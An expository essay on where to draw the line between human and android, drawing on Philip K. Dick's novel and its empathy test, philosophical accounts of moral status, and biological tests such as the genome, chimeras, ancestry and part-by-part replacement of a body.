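# Where to Draw the Line Between Human and Android: Narrow and Broad Definitions of Personhood

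## What is being asked, and where does the question come from?

Personhood is the standing of a being to whom others owe full moral consideration. Adult human beings ordinarily have it. Killing one without justification is murder, buying one is slavery, and one adult's interests count for as much as another's. Some philosophers think this standing comes from membership of the species *Homo sapiens*, while others think it comes from abilities that most members of the species have, such as reasoning, feeling or self-awareness. Most adults have both, so the disagreement has few practical consequences for them. An android, an artificial being made to resemble a human, might have the abilities without belonging to the species. Newborn babies and people with severe brain damage belong to the species but lack some of these abilities.

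In everyday speech, "human" can refer to a being's species or to its moral standing, so it helps to separate four terms. A *human being*, in the biological sense, is a member of *Homo sapiens*. A *person* is a being of any species or material with the full standing that adult human beings ordinarily have. A being has *moral status* if it matters for its own sake. Moral status is broader than personhood and can come in degrees, so a dog may have some moral status without being a person. A *legal person* is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties. Corporations are legal persons, though few people would say that a corporation matters for its own sake. An android may be made of metal or living tissue, and the question about it is usually whether it is a person, which is separate from the often easier question of whether it is biologically human.

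### The androids and the specials

Philosophers and literary critics have often approached the subject through Philip K. Dick's science fiction novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968), in which a police force must tell androids from human beings and kills the androids it finds. Ridley Scott loosely adapted the book as the film *Blade Runner* (1982).

The story takes place in San Francisco after a nuclear war has covered the Earth in radioactive dust. Most survivors have left for colonies on other planets, and each emigrant receives an android servant as an incentive to go. The androids are organic, with a manufactured brain unit running a body that looks identical to a human one. Some kill their owners and escape to Earth, where they are not allowed. Rick Deckard, a bounty hunter for the San Francisco police, earns a thousand dollars for each android he "retires", the official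 word for killing.

The police used to rely on intelligence tests, but those tests have caught no androids since the crude models of the 1970s. The newest brain unit, the Nexus-6, makes an android cleverer than some classes of human beings. The police switched to empathy tests, currently the Voigt-Kampff scale, after more than fifty androids of an earlier model had reached Earth, some of which went undetected for up to a year. Deckard sticks a wired disk to the subject's cheek to measure blushing and shines a thin beam of light into one eye to measure changes of tension in the eye muscles. He then describes a series of social situations, most of which involve a dead or suffering animal, and watches two gauges. The subject's spoken answers do not count. When one subject hears about a cook who drops a live lobster into boiling water, she calls it awful and depraved, but the needles stay still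 and Deckard judges her reaction to be simulated. A reaction that comes a fraction of a second late is also suspicious.

The instruments measure bodily reactions, but the police use the readings as evidence of something mental. Deckard concedes that androids have the same reactions, at least potentially, but his questions don't trigger them. Tests of personhood fall roughly into three kinds. A physical or biological test is based on body, tissue, genes, species or manner of origin, a capacity test on mental abilities, and a behavioural test on what a being says and does. The Voigt-Kampff scale is best understood as a capacity test, although it takes its readings from the skin and the eye.

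The novel also has a biological test, a bone marrow analysis that can settle whether someone is an android. The test is painful and takes a long time on a living subject, and the courts have held that nobody has to undergo it because it could be self-incriminating. Time matters less when testing the corpse of a "retired" android. So the police define an android by its origin and tissue, but in practice they identify one by its apparent lack of empathy, shoot it on that basis, and could confirm what it was afterwards.

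A rival police station in the book uses the Boneli test, which times a reflex in the nerve cells of the upper spine. In *Policing the Boundaries*, a study of the chapters set in that station, Dániel Panka contrasts this test of bodily form with the Voigt-Kampff scale, which he calls behavioural. He also notes that the androids' manufacturer is already working on the spinal nerves. A physical difference like this one therefore lasts only until someone has a commercial reason to remove it.

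The authorities sort humans as well as androids. The dust damages the genes and minds of people who stay on Earth, and periodic medical examinations establish who is still a "regular", able to reproduce within the limits set by law. Those who fall outside the limits become "specials". They may not emigrate, and Dick writes that even a special who accepted sterilisation "ceased, in effect, to be part of mankind". John Isidore, who drives a truck for a firm that repairs artificial animals, is a special because of his genes. He has also failed a test of minimum mental faculties, which in slang makes him a "chickenhead". He is grateful that his employer has "accepted him as human". He has lost standing even though nobody in the book doubts that he is biologically human.

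### The inspector's warning

Before Deckard uses the empathy test on the Nexus-6, his superior, Inspector Harry Bryant, raises the main difficulty with it. A group of psychiatrists in Leningrad want to try the test on selected schizoid and schizophrenic patients with what psychiatrists call flattening of affect, a marked reduction in emotional response. Deckard replies that this is what the test measures. The psychiatrists have concluded that a small class of human beings could not pass it. A bounty hunter who tested one of them on duty would identify the person as an android and fire, and as Bryant says, "You'd be wrong, but by then they'd be dead."

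Deckard answers that such people would all be in institutions, so no bounty hunter would come across them. Bryant agrees, except in the case of a person whose breakdown was so recent and sudden that nobody had noticed it. Deckard puts the odds of that at a million to one, though he sees the point. Bryant then adds that the test can go wrong either way. If it misses androids, the police have no means of finding the ones that have escaped. If it marks a human being as an android, the result would be "awkward", but the department could keep it quiet indefinitely. The people who run the test would therefore hear a great deal about the androids it missed, but could hide the cases where it misidentified a human.

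Bryant sends Deckard to the manufacturer, the Rosen Association in Seattle, to try the scale on a mixed group of androids and human beings. The first subject is Rachael Rosen, whom the company presents as the niece of its head. Her readings are those of an android, and Deckard says so. The Rosens reply that she is a human being who reacts oddly because she spent fourteen of her eighteen years on a spaceship with only nine adults. Deckard believes them. The Rosens then offer him an owl if he will go on using the scale. As they leave him to think it over, he asks to put one more question to Rachael and remarks that his briefcase is made of the skin of human babies. The needles swing wildly, but a moment too late, and he concludes that she is an android after all, which she had not known herself.

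Deckard's first result for Rachael was right, but he could not defend it. A strange childhood explained her readings just as well as an artificial origin did, and only the marrow test could have shown which was true. After this, Panka finds it hard to share Deckard's confidence in the scale. He even argues that it works only once in the novel, when Deckard takes the test himself and discovers that he feels empathy for certain androids. That is rather harsh, since the scale did classify Rachael correctly, but the other cases are not encouraging. An android shoots Deckard's colleague in the middle of a test, another talks her way around the questions, and Deckard kills the last three without testing them.

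### Conditions, lines and errors

A definition sets conditions for belonging to a class. A condition is *necessary* if everything in the class meets it, and *sufficient* if everything that meets it is in the class. Being unmarried is necessary for being a bachelor but not sufficient, because spinsters are unmarried too. An exact definition lists conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient, so anyone can use the list to decide whether something belongs.

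The philosopher James Okapal (2023), in *Disentangling Human Nature from Moral Status*, gives a deliberately bad definition of "human being". It requires forty-six chromosomes and genetic material that came together through sexual intercourse. The great majority of human beings meet both conditions, but people with Down syndrome have more than forty-six chromosomes, and a child conceived in a laboratory dish fails the second condition. The definition treats what is usual as a requirement. Okapal mentions an alternative from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that some classes rest on family resemblance. Their members share overlapping similarities, as relatives do, but need not all have any one feature in common.

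Definitions of personhood also differ in two ways that people often confuse. They can be *narrow* or *broad*, depending on how many kinds of being they count as persons, and *sharp* or *vague*, depending on whether they leave borderline cases. Every combination is possible. "Anything with exactly forty-six human chromosomes" is sharp and narrow, while "anything that weighs more than a gram" is sharp and absurdly broad. "Adults of sound judgement" is narrow but vague, because people would dispute endlessly who qualifies. "Anything that can suffer" is broad and vague, because it leaves doubt about insects. Sharp definitions are attractive because officials can apply them without argument, but they can still draw the line in the wrong place.

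The sharp line between human and android may also come from the testers rather than from what they test. The Voigt-Kampff apparatus has dials with green and red zones, and during Rachael's test the needles stop at various points. If empathy comes in degrees, as these readings suggest, then the verdict of "android" or "human" depends on a cut-off that somebody chose.

Each kind of condition can lead to its own kind of mistake. *Wrongful exclusion*, treating a person as a non-person, happens when someone requires a feature that some persons lack. *Wrongful inclusion*, treating a non-person as a person, happens when someone accepts as enough a feature that some non-persons have. With a given test, reducing one mistake usually increases the other. If the police demanded a stronger reaction before letting a subject go, they would catch more androids but also shoot more psychiatric patients. Accepting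 a weaker reaction would have the opposite effect.

Wrongful exclusion and wrongful inclusion need not do equal harm. In Bryant's example, a wrongful exclusion ends in a death, which can't be undone. An android that passes as human can also get people killed. Polokov, the android who shot Deckard's colleague, had been posing as a badly deteriorated special. But danger is a poor guide to personhood, because many persons are dangerous, and they are ordinarily arrested and tried.

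Bryant also defines an error as the scale marking a human being as an android, or an android as human. He does not consider that some androids might be persons. If some are, even a perfectly accurate test would wrongly exclude them, and improving a test's accuracy would only mean that more of them are killed. A test's accuracy therefore doesn't settle whether the distinction it draws matters morally.

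A minor episode with a cat shows another way good imitations cause trouble. Isidore collects what he takes for an electric cat with a short circuit. He feels through its fur for the control panel and battery cables, admires the workmanship when he cannot find them, and gives up when it stops moving. The cat was real, and it has died. His colleague says in his defence that imitation animals now come with built-in "disease" circuits and that people rarely see any other kind. The characters' definition of a cat is sound, but convincing fakes have made everyone slower to believe that a cat is real.

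### Four questions about one being

Okapal argues that much of the commentary on Dick goes astray because "human" has a descriptive meaning and a moral one, and readers slide between them. He separates four questions, taking part of the scheme from the philosopher Benjamin Hale:

| Question | Okapal's term | In the case of the android Roy Baty |
|---|---|---|
| How did the being come to exist? | ontogeny | A manufacturer made him. |
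| What is it? | ontology | An organic android, supposedly without empathy. |
| Does it count morally? | considerability | Disputed. |
| How much does it count? | significance | Disputed, and only relevant if he counts at all. |

The questions of origin and nature are matters of fact, at least in principle. Whether a being counts, and how much, are questions about what others ought to do. Answers to the factual questions can support answers to the moral ones, but only with a further claim, such as that whatever can feel pain counts. That claim needs its own argument, because a bone marrow test can't establish it.

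The moral questions divide further into whether a being is a *moral agent*, which can act rightly or wrongly and so deserve praise or blame, and whether it is a *moral patient*, which others can wrong. Most adults are both, while babies and, on many views, animals are only patients. This gives three possible answers about Roy Baty, who kills people in the novel. If he is both an agent and a patient, he is to blame for the deaths, and others should treat him much as they would a human killer. If he is only a patient, he is not to blame, but killing him still needs a good reason. If he is neither, he can no more be blamed or wronged than a piece of concrete that falls off a building, and Deckard may do with him as he likes.

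The novel opens with a confusion of this sort. Deckard's wife calls him a murderer, and he replies that he has never killed a human being. He answers a moral accusation with a fact about species or origin. His reply works only if human beings alone can be murdered, which is the point in dispute.

The Voigt-Kampff scale raises a deeper version of the problem. Almost every question concerns harm to an animal, and a subject passes by reacting as though the animal mattered. The test therefore assumes that animals matter morally, though nobody in the story thinks they are human. So the police rely on the idea that a being can matter morally without being human, and then kill androids for not being human. As Okapal observes, anyone who treats "human" and "matters morally" as the same class must say either that the test is illegitimate or that lobsters are human beings. Separating the two removes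 the puzzle, but the police then lack an argument for why an animal with little empathy deserves concern and an android does not.

Isidore's treatment shows how a judgment about someone's nature can turn into a judgment about how important he is. He fails a test of his mental faculties and loses rights that have little to do with what the test measured. One could accept that he should not fly a spaceship and still see no reason to stop him from travelling in one.

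Okapal's treatment of Isidore is less convincing. He argues that Isidore is not a full moral agent, partly because Isidore befriends the androids and does not report them, which a "regular" would supposedly recognise as too great a risk. But that counts against Isidore's judgement only if the androids have no claim on him or the danger outweighs their claim. Deckard, who is a regular, also comes to feel for androids, and nobody takes that as proof that he has stopped being responsible for his actions. Okapal also uses the word "human" somewhat loosely, sometimes for biological origin and sometimes, following Dick, for the capacity to empathise, so that Isidore is "a human being because of his ability to empathize". In the biological sense, Isidore would be a human being even if he had no empathy.

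### Dick's own definition

Dick returned to the subject in the essay *Man, Android and Machine* (1975). He uses "android" in a private sense, for a thing that deceives people into taking it for one of themselves and does not care what happens to other living creatures, whether or not it came from a laboratory. He says such beings differ from us in behaviour but not in essence. "Human" refers to "a way of being in the world", whatever a being's origin. If a machine interrupts its usual work to help someone, he writes, that person will gratefully credit it with a humanity that no engineer could find by tracing its circuits. Several machines in Dick's fiction, including some taxis, show this kind of kindness.

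In the same passage, Dick says that a human being without proper empathy is the same as an android built to lack it. His definition is therefore broad enough that a taxi can count as human, but narrow enough that a man born of human parents can fail to. The line is not sharp, since Dick doesn't say how much kindness is enough or how often it has to appear.

When Bryant warns Deckard "You'd be wrong", he assumes that the patients are human by birth and that empathy is only evidence of it. But if empathy is what makes someone human, the scale would have classified the patients correctly, and Deckard would have made no mistake in shooting them. Few readers will accept that. The philosopher Deborah Knight, whom the blog Aesthetics for Birds quotes on the film, gives the ordinary view: "sociopaths are human, too, after all." She is speaking of humanity, but her objection also applies to personhood.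 A person's lack of feeling for others may be a reason to watch him carefully, but it is hard to see how it could cancel what others owe him.

Dick also judges machines and people by different standards. He calls the taxi "human" because of what it does, expressly setting aside what is inside it, but he denies the cold man that name because of what the man does not feel. A man without warmth who regularly stops to help strangers ought to qualify as human by the standard for taxis, and the taxi ought to fail the standard for men unless there is some feeling behind its helpfulness. Dick partly acknowledges the difficulty later in the essay, when he warns that a gentle mask may hide a killer and a frightening one a harmless creature. He concludes that one has to penetrate to the heart of each, but he does not explain how. The police in his novel try to do this using a disk and a beam of light.

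The idea's appeal is easier to understand from its origin. According to *What is one of the questions which most interests Philip K. Dick?*, a course page on a University of British Columbia blog, Dick came across the diary of an SS man stationed in Poland who complained that the cries of starving children kept him awake at night. Dick decided that the word "human" did not apply to such a defective mind. His horror needs no defence, but the classification is awkward because we hold the SS man responsible for what he did. We do so because we see him as a person who could have acted otherwise, not as a faulty machine.

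Dick can be read more charitably. Gilbert McInnis (2018), in *The Posthuman Vision of Philip K. Dick*, cites a 1981 interview in which Dick called the android a metaphor for people who are physically human but behave in a non-human way. On this reading, Dick was criticising people, not setting criteria for who counts as human, and "human" means roughly "humane". This fits the tone of the essay and avoids the conclusion about the Leningrad patients. But his definition then no longer answers the question of who is a person, because it becomes a standard of conduct that someone can fail to meet and still be a person.

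The science fiction writer Kim Stanley Robinson, whose reading Okapal reports, had already found both ideas in the novel. Robinson argues that it contrasts human with android and human with inhuman. The reader first assumes that the two contrasts coincide, and the plot then shows that they don't. Isidore and Deckard are humane human beings, while the bounty hunter Phil Resch is a cruel one. The opera singer Luba Luft is a humane android, while Roy and Irmgard Baty are cruel androids. Robinson concludes that the contrast with androids is inessential and the contrast with cruelty is vitally important. Okapal complains that each label joins a moral word to a descriptive one. That seems a little unfair, because Robinson pairs the words to show that they vary independently. But Robinson does not establish that the cruel characters have any less claim to be left alive.

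### Is empathy a real difference or a convenient one?

All this assumes that the androids in the novel lack empathy, which some critics doubt. Jill Galvan, in *Entering the Posthuman Collective* (1997), points to Rachael, who says she was close friends with one of Deckard's targets for almost two years, and who later pushes Deckard's goat off a roof, out of jealousy or in revenge for the androids he has killed. Jealousy and the desire for revenge are feelings, but neither is empathy, so the friendship is better evidence, if Rachael is telling the truth.

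Galvan's second and stronger argument concerns the human side. The questions on the Voigt-Kampff scale involve a deer's head on a wall, a bearskin rug and a lobster in a pot. Most real people have seen such things without blushing. The characters react strongly because the dust has killed nearly all the animals in their world and their religion makes caring for animals a duty. The police treat this response as natural to humans, but it is largely learned, and many of the novel's first readers would have failed the test. The Rosens' story about the spaceship was false, but it was plausible because a human who grew up outside that culture might well have had the same readings as Rachael.

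The philosopher Helen Beebee, whom Aesthetics for Birds also quotes, goes further and suggests that the importance of empathy in the book is really a ploy to make everyone believe that androids lack the essence of personhood, so that people can enslave and kill them with impunity. The novel gives this some support. The colonists need servants, the company sells them, and Deckard admits that thinking of androids as solitary predators makes his job palatable. This doesn't make the criterion false, because people can have a selfish motive for a true belief. But the motive is a reason to ask for independent evidence, and the chief evidence in the story comes from a scale whose users have already decided what the result should be.

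Deckard tells Luba Luft that an android does not care what happens to another android, and that this is one of the signs he looks for. "Then you must be an android," she answers. Resch soon kills her without remorse, and the scale confirms that he is human. Deckard finds that he sympathized with her.

Critics disagree about what this change in Deckard means. In Galvan's reading, he gradually accepts that humans and machines already share one community. McInnis thinks he is losing his humanity as he grows attached to machines and colder towards living creatures, and cites Dick's remark that it would be a tragedy if Deckard and the androids met on equal terms. But Dick was talking about a film script, and in his essay he was willing to call a kind machine human. It is also odd to treat Deckard's growing sympathy as a sign that he lacks sympathy. Galvan's account fits the scenes with Luft better.

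Panka argues that Deckard still draws lines. At the end of the novel, Deckard brings home a toad that he believes to be alive, and his wife finds the control panel in its belly. He says that electric things have their lives too, "paltry as those lives are", but that he would prefer to know. Panka reasons that Deckard would have no need to know if it made no difference to him whether the toad was real. In Panka's reading, Deckard now draws the line by how a being lives, whether it is human or android, but still regards an electric life as a lesser one.

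## Can a physical or biological test pick out all human beings and only them?

The bone marrow analysis in Dick's novel gives good evidence of whether someone is an android, but it doesn't define what a human being is, since someone with a strange marrow disease would still be human.

A definition needs a feature that every member of *Homo sapiens* has and nothing else does. The usual candidates are body shape, living tissue, the genome, human parents and birth.

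### Shape and tissue

Under the rule of shape, something is a human being if and only if it has the outward form of one, with a face, a trunk, two arms and two legs in the usual places. A good waxwork and Dick's androids meet this test, but a baby born without arms does not. The rule could count artificial limbs, but then it is hard to see why it should not also count a wholly artificial body with the right outline.

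Requiring living tissue excludes a waxwork but not a dog. Requiring the tissue to be human excludes the dog, but a kidney awaiting transplant would still qualify. A better rule is that a human being is a whole living organism composed of human cells. This rule needs exceptions, because it would otherwise exclude anyone with a steel hip or a pacemaker, and even people without implants, since a human body carries roughly as many bacteria as human cells. Surgeons have also put gene-edited pig hearts and kidneys into living patients, as *Will Human-Animal Chimeras Cause Moral Confusion?* (2025) mentions, and it would be odd to call those patients only partly human.

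If a human being may contain some animal tissue, an animal may presumably contain some human tissue. Biologists call an organism with cells from different genetic origins a *chimera*. In *Human-Mouse Chimerism for Organogenesis Without Neural or Germline Contributions*, Ye, Kadier and colleagues (2026) injected human embryonic stem cells into mouse embryos, which then grew in surrogate mice. In fetuses about two weeks old, between 0.02 and 0.09 per cent of the cells the team counted were human. In another experiment, which used more specialised human cells, the team let some chimeras be born and kept them for up to a week. These chimeras looked and behaved much like ordinary newborn mice, but a rule that requires only some living human tissue would classify them as human beings.

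Requiring all of a being's cells to be human is too strict, and requiring only some is too lax. A test could set a percentage instead, but people would have to agree on how to measure it before they could argue about where to set it. When Ye and colleagues photographed areas rich in human cells, about one cell in ten was human, though the average for the whole animal was far lower. The review *Immunometabolism of Liver Xenotransplantation and Prospective Solutions* (2025) describes pig fetuses in which 40 to 60 per cent of the cells in certain organs came from human stem cells, but we can infer little about the whole pig from those figures. Whether human cells are detected at all also depends on the method. Another review, *Porcine xenotransplantation in the clinical era* (2026), reports that researchers who injected human cells into unborn piglets later found them in up to 21 per cent of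 the piglets by one method and 51 per cent by another.

The position of the cells also seems to matter more than their number. Ye and colleagues disabled two genes in their stem cells to stop them from forming brain tissue, eggs or sperm, because international guidelines urge researchers to keep human cells out of those places. A mouse with a human liver worries people less than a mouse with a partly human brain because their concern is what the animal might think or feel, and a cell count is a poor measure of that.

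### The genome and the missing essence

The third, seemingly much more precise rule is that a human being is an organism whose cells carry a human genome. It is hard to say what makes a genome human, even though any competent laboratory can tell human blood from chimpanzee blood. *Crossing Species Boundaries* (Robert and Baylis, 2003) points out that the two draft human genomes published in 2001 were composites. One combined DNA from tens or hundreds of people, and the other from five, chiefly Craig Venter, the former president of the company that produced it. Any two people share about 99.9 per cent of their sequence, but the differences fall in different places for different pairs, so there is no fixed 99.9 per cent that everybody has. Much of what people share is also present in mice, worms and yeast.

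There might still be a short list of genetic changes that every human being has and no other creature has ever had. Geneticists have looked for one by comparing living people with Neanderthals and Denisovans, two extinct groups of close relatives. An earlier count listed 31,389 places in the genome where all living people seemed to carry a new version and the extinct groups the old one. Kuhlwilm and Boeckx, in *A catalog of single nucleotide changes distinguishing modern humans from archaic hominins* (2019), found only 12,027. The number fell mainly because researchers had by then sequenced many more living people, some of whom carried the old version, though Kuhlwilm and Boeckx also used an additional archaic genome and different filters.

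The list has kept shrinking. In *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults*, Molz, Lana Alberro and colleagues (2025) searched for exceptions to 37 of the supposedly universal changes, all of which alter a protein, among about 455,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. They found 103 people who carried the archaic version at one or more of 17 positions. Nearly all had one archaic and one modern copy, so a test that required only one modern copy could still count them as human, but one woman had two archaic copies and would fail even that test.

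The team also looked at a change in a gene called *TKTL1*, which earlier laboratory experiments had linked to frontal lobe growth. Sixty-two participants carried the archaic version. The five whose brain scans the team could use had ordinary frontal lobes, and four of the nine men in the comparison of qualifications had a degree. Samples this small can rule out only very large effects, but the results do show that someone can lack the "human" version of a well-known gene and lead an ordinary human life. Molz and colleagues suggest abandoning the idea of fully fixed differences.

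A looser genetic rule would do better. Kuhlwilm and Boeckx also counted 29,358 positions at which more than 99.5 per cent of the copies in living people are the modern kind. A rule that required a match at, say, 95 per cent of these positions would probably separate every living person from every chimpanzee. But if a baby with two human parents matched at only 94 per cent, everyone would conclude that the rule was wrong about the baby. The score, like the marrow analysis, would be good evidence of membership in the species, but membership itself would depend on something else.

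### Why biologists define a species by ancestry

Most biologists define membership in a species by descent rather than by a shared trait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species* explains why the search for such a trait was unlikely to succeed. To be the essence of a species, a trait would have to occur in every member for as long as the species lasted, and in no other organism, living or extinct. A mutation that removes the trait from a single newborn is enough to rule it out. Other species may also share the trait, because related species inherit many of the same genes from common ancestors, and distant ones can evolve the same feature separately, as primates and pandas did with opposable thumbs.

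In *On Human Nature* (1986), the philosopher of biology David Hull argues that variation is part of what it is to be a species, because natural selection needs variation to work on. He concludes that if all human beings happened to share some set of traits at this moment, that would be largely an accident, and basing ethics on those traits would mean basing it on "historical happenstance". The philosopher Machery replies in *Plea for human nature* that one important notion of human nature survives, roughly the traits that most human beings have because of how the species evolved. That may well be right, but a test that has to cover all human beings can't rely on traits that only most of them have.

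Hull and the biologist Michael Ghiselin proposed that a species is more like a single, spread-out individual than a chemical substance. Copper is the same substance wherever it occurs, but a species has one beginning and can't begin again after it dies out, because selection can change a species only through traits that parents pass to offspring, which requires an unbroken physical chain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a species to a family, in which a son's best friend may look just like him and still not be a relative. Likewise, a creature from another planet that matched a human being gene for gene would not belong to *Homo sapiens*, but a baby born without any capacity for language or reason does.

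This view has rivals, since biologists use more than twenty definitions of a species and choose among them to suit the problem. The best-known defines a species as a group of populations that can breed with one another but not with outsiders. Robert and Baylis observe that if the test is whether populations actually interbreed, two human communities kept apart by religious intolerance would count as separate species. Another approach defines a species by a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of common causes, such as interbreeding and shared patterns of development, though no single property is necessary, much as in Wittgenstein's family resemblance. But males differ from females and caterpillars from butterflies, and the usual reason for grouping such different organisms in one species is that they share a line of descent.

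The philosopher Michael Devitt objects that ancestry doesn't explain why zebras have stripes, and concludes that species must have some internal essence. But the essence he proposes is again a cluster of properties, which would not supply a single gene or trait to test for.

### Parents and birth

Under a simple ancestry test, a being is human if and only if both its parents were. This test correctly includes the armless baby and the pacemaker patient and excludes the kidney. But the parents' status depends on that of their own parents, and so on back. If the chain never stops, either no human beings have ever existed or our fish ancestors were human.

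Neanderthals pose a problem for a test that requires both parents to be human. They shared an ancestral population with modern humans about 550,000 to 765,000 years ago, according to *Functional Analyses of Transcription Factor Binding Sites*, and the two groups later had children together. As a result, about 2 per cent of the genome of present-day people outside Africa closely resembles the Neanderthal genome, according to *Using the Neandertal genome to study the evolution of small insertions*. *The evolutionary history of human spindle genes includes back-and-forth gene flow* reports that genes also passed from modern humans to Neanderthals. If Neanderthals were not human, the first mixed children fail the test, and so do all their descendants, including most people now alive. One can avoid this by counting Neanderthals as human or by requiring only one human parent. The second option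 would also admit the offspring of a human and any other species with which humans could have children.

Laboratory-made eggs and sperm raise the different question of who counts as a parent. In 2025 researchers in Oregon put the nucleus of a skin cell into a donated egg whose own nucleus they had removed, then got it to shed half of its 46 chromosomes so that a sperm could fertilise the egg. Observador's *Cientistas avançam no tratamento da infertilidade criando óvulos artificiais* (2025) reports that about ten of these eggs became embryos that lasted a few days, with numerous abnormalities, and that one of the researchers expects at least ten more years of work before patients benefit. The following summer a Californian company, Conception, announced that it had grown early egg cells from stem cells derived from blood. Raj (2026), in *US startup creates human egg cells from stem cells*,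 notes that this is the company's own claim, that the eggs are immature and that trials are far off. Laboratory-made sperm is at a similar stage, and Delange (2026) calls its commercialisation premature in the title of *Male infertility and the premature commercialisation of in vitro spermatogenesis*.

A child conceived in this way would fit the idea of a lineage, because an unbroken series of living cells would connect it to the people who gave the blood or skin, and few would hesitate to call them its parents. Robert and Baylis raise a stranger case, in which a mouse with human sperm mates with a mouse with human eggs. The embryo would be human in its genes and remoter ancestry, but its parents, in the sense of the animals that mated, would be mice. That remains far-fetched, but EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice* (2026) describes how researchers in Pennsylvania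 transplanted human cells into live mice and saw some of them begin the cell division that leads to sperm, though the cells could not mature.

Embryo models go further because they form without an egg, sperm or fertilisation. They are clusters of stem cells that arrange themselves somewhat like an early embryo. Researchers use them to study development, and a model that resembles an embryo at one stage may not be able to become a baby. If one ever did, the donor of the stem cells would be something between the child's parent and its twin. The child would descend from human beings but have no parents in the usual sense. Anyone who defines humans by ancestry therefore has to specify which connections count. On Hull's view, an organism must be "appropriately" connected to the rest of its species, but people had little reason to define that word when there was only one way to make a baby.

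Birth is the simplest of the five tests and the worst. It defines a human being as any creature born to a woman. This excludes a child from an artificial womb and a fetus a minute before delivery, though the fetus surely already belongs to a species. The definition is also too broad, because the animal that carries an embryo doesn't determine its species. Mares have given birth to zebra foals, and if a woman could carry an ape's embryo to term, the newborn ape would count as human.

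### A woman replaced part by part

The hard cases so far have concerned how a being begins, but *Affirmative Action for Androids*, by the philosopher Licon, describes one about what a being might become. In this thought experiment, which Licon credits to Daniel Dennett, a rare disease is killing a patient's cells, and the only treatment is to replace the body, including the brain, with synthetic parts bit by bit over months or years. The patient notices almost nothing and keeps the same memories, values and personality.

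Suppose the patient is a woman called Ruth and the treatment takes ten thousand small operations. The surgeons replace a hip first, then her limbs, blood and organs, and finally her brain. Each new part does the same job as the old one, and Ruth talks and behaves throughout as she always did.

If surgeons replace a woman's body part by part, she can pass the shape test throughout, as long as they keep her original outline. If they gave her wheels in the first month, she would fail at once, even with nearly all of her body intact. Under a strict tissue test, which allows no artificial parts, she stops being human when she gets an artificial hip. Under a lax one, which requires only some living tissue, she remains human until her last living cell is gone, even if that cell is in a toe and her brain was replaced the day before. She also passes the genome test as long as she has a cell with her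 DNA in it. She might pass it even after that, if someone had stored her full sequence on a chip and the test counted the information itself.

Ruth always passes the tests of parents and birth, because surgery can't change who her parents were or how she was born. But this assumes that the figure who leaves the hospital is still Ruth. Suppose the manufacturer uses spare parts to assemble a second body identical to her final one. No examination could show which of the two had a human mother. The ancestry tests can separate them only if the tester knows their histories and has already decided that Ruth survived.

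A rule that required more than half of Ruth to be human would not help much. Red blood cells make up roughly four-fifths of the cells in a human body but only a few per cent of its weight. When the surgeons replace her blood, she loses most of her cells but keeps most of her weight, so whether she passes depends on which measure the rule uses. Even with an agreed measure, she would stop counting as human after a single operation, perhaps the replacement of part of a calf muscle, that changed nothing important about her. Moving the line to 40 or 60 per cent would only shift it to a different operation. Measured by weight, a woman with an artificial brain and an otherwise untouched body would be 98 per cent human, and one who had kept only her own brain would be 2 per cent human, because the brain is about 2 per cent of the body's weight.

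Robert and Baylis illustrate such rules with a 1998 case, in which an American company said it had put human nuclei into cow eggs after removing the eggs' own nuclei. They say any resulting creature would get 99 per cent of its DNA from the human donor and 1 per cent from the cow. The cow's share would be in the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Robert and Baylis ask whether that 1 per cent would make the creature an animal, and compare this to the American practice of classifying people with one-eighth black ancestry as black. The 1 per cent figure depends on counting every copy of the mitochondrial DNA, of which a cell holds a great many. A single copy is less than a thousandth of 1 per cent as long as the DNA in the nucleus.

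Licon uses the replacement case to argue about moral standing. He says the patient clearly keeps hers throughout, so standing can't depend on what someone is made of, and an android with a similar psychology deserves similar treatment. The first step is persuasive if the patient continues to think and feel, but anyone who believes that consciousness needs a living body will deny that she does. The second step is weaker because the patient might keep her standing by having once been a human being, as people keep a nationality they could no longer acquire, and an android has no such past. Licon would need to show that her standing depends on her present mind rather than her human past, and the case alone doesn't show this.

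### The heap

Ruth's case is an instance of the *sorites* problem, named after the Greek word for a heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap. Repeat this often enough and a single grain is a heap. Applied to Ruth, the argument has two premises:

1. Before any operation, Ruth is a human being.
2. For any number *n*, if she is a human being after *n* operations, she is still one after *n* + 1.

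It follows that Ruth is still a human being after ten thousand operations, even though she has no living cells left. But the argument also works in reverse. If the final figure is not a human being, and undoing one small operation can't make it one, then Ruth was not a human being before the first operation. The two arguments have equally plausible steps but contradictory conclusions, so at least one premise is wrong.

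Most philosophers think the second premise fails, but they disagree about how. Some think Ruth stops being human at an exact operation, though nobody could discover which. Others think that for a long stretch in the middle, it is neither true nor false that she is human. A third view is that being human comes in degrees. If each operation takes away one ten-thousandth of her humanity, the second premise is very nearly true at every step, but after ten thousand operations she is not human at all.

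All of these answers leave the clear cases intact, just as noon differs from midnight even though dusk has no first second. The argument doesn't settle whether Ruth at the end is the same kind of thing as Ruth at the beginning. Nor does it make the category useless. Hull argued that species have no essences because they originate gradually, with no principled point at which one becomes the next, yet biologists still classify animals without much trouble. Reasoning and feeling also fade by degrees, so the problem isn't specific to physical tests.

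An arbitrary cut-off can be sensible when little depends on exactly where it falls. A country has to choose some voting age, even though nobody's judgment changes overnight, and someone who just misses it only has to wait. Being on the wrong side of a line between human beings and everything else could be much worse. Robert and Baylis think this explains some of the unease about chimeras. People ordinarily give full moral standing to every member of the human species, but treat an animal according to whether they keep it for food, company or research. A part-human creature fits neither practice. Robert and Baylis offer the resulting "moral confusion" as a tentative reason against making such creatures. It is a reason for caution, but the confusion comes from attaching an all-or-nothing status to a category with blurred edges, and people would still have to decide how to treat a chimera that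 already existed.

The table applies the five tests to four cases. Ruth has had her last operation. The child comes from an egg and sperm made in a laboratory, and a woman carries it to term. The android is an adult body that a company assembled from living cells, without an embryo at any stage.

| Test | Ruth | Child from lab-made gametes | Neanderthal | Android of living tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
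| Body shape | Passes if the parts keep her outline | Passes | Passes, unless the rule specifies a modern skull | Passes |
| Living human tissue | Fails | Passes | Depends on whether Neanderthal cells count as human | Passes if the cells are human |
| Human genome | Fails, unless a stored sequence counts | Passes | Fails a strict list of modern variants, as some living people do | Passes if the company used a human genome |
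| Human parents | Passes if she is still Ruth | Passes if the cell donors count as parents | Depends on the definition of a species | Fails, unless a cell donor counts as a parent |
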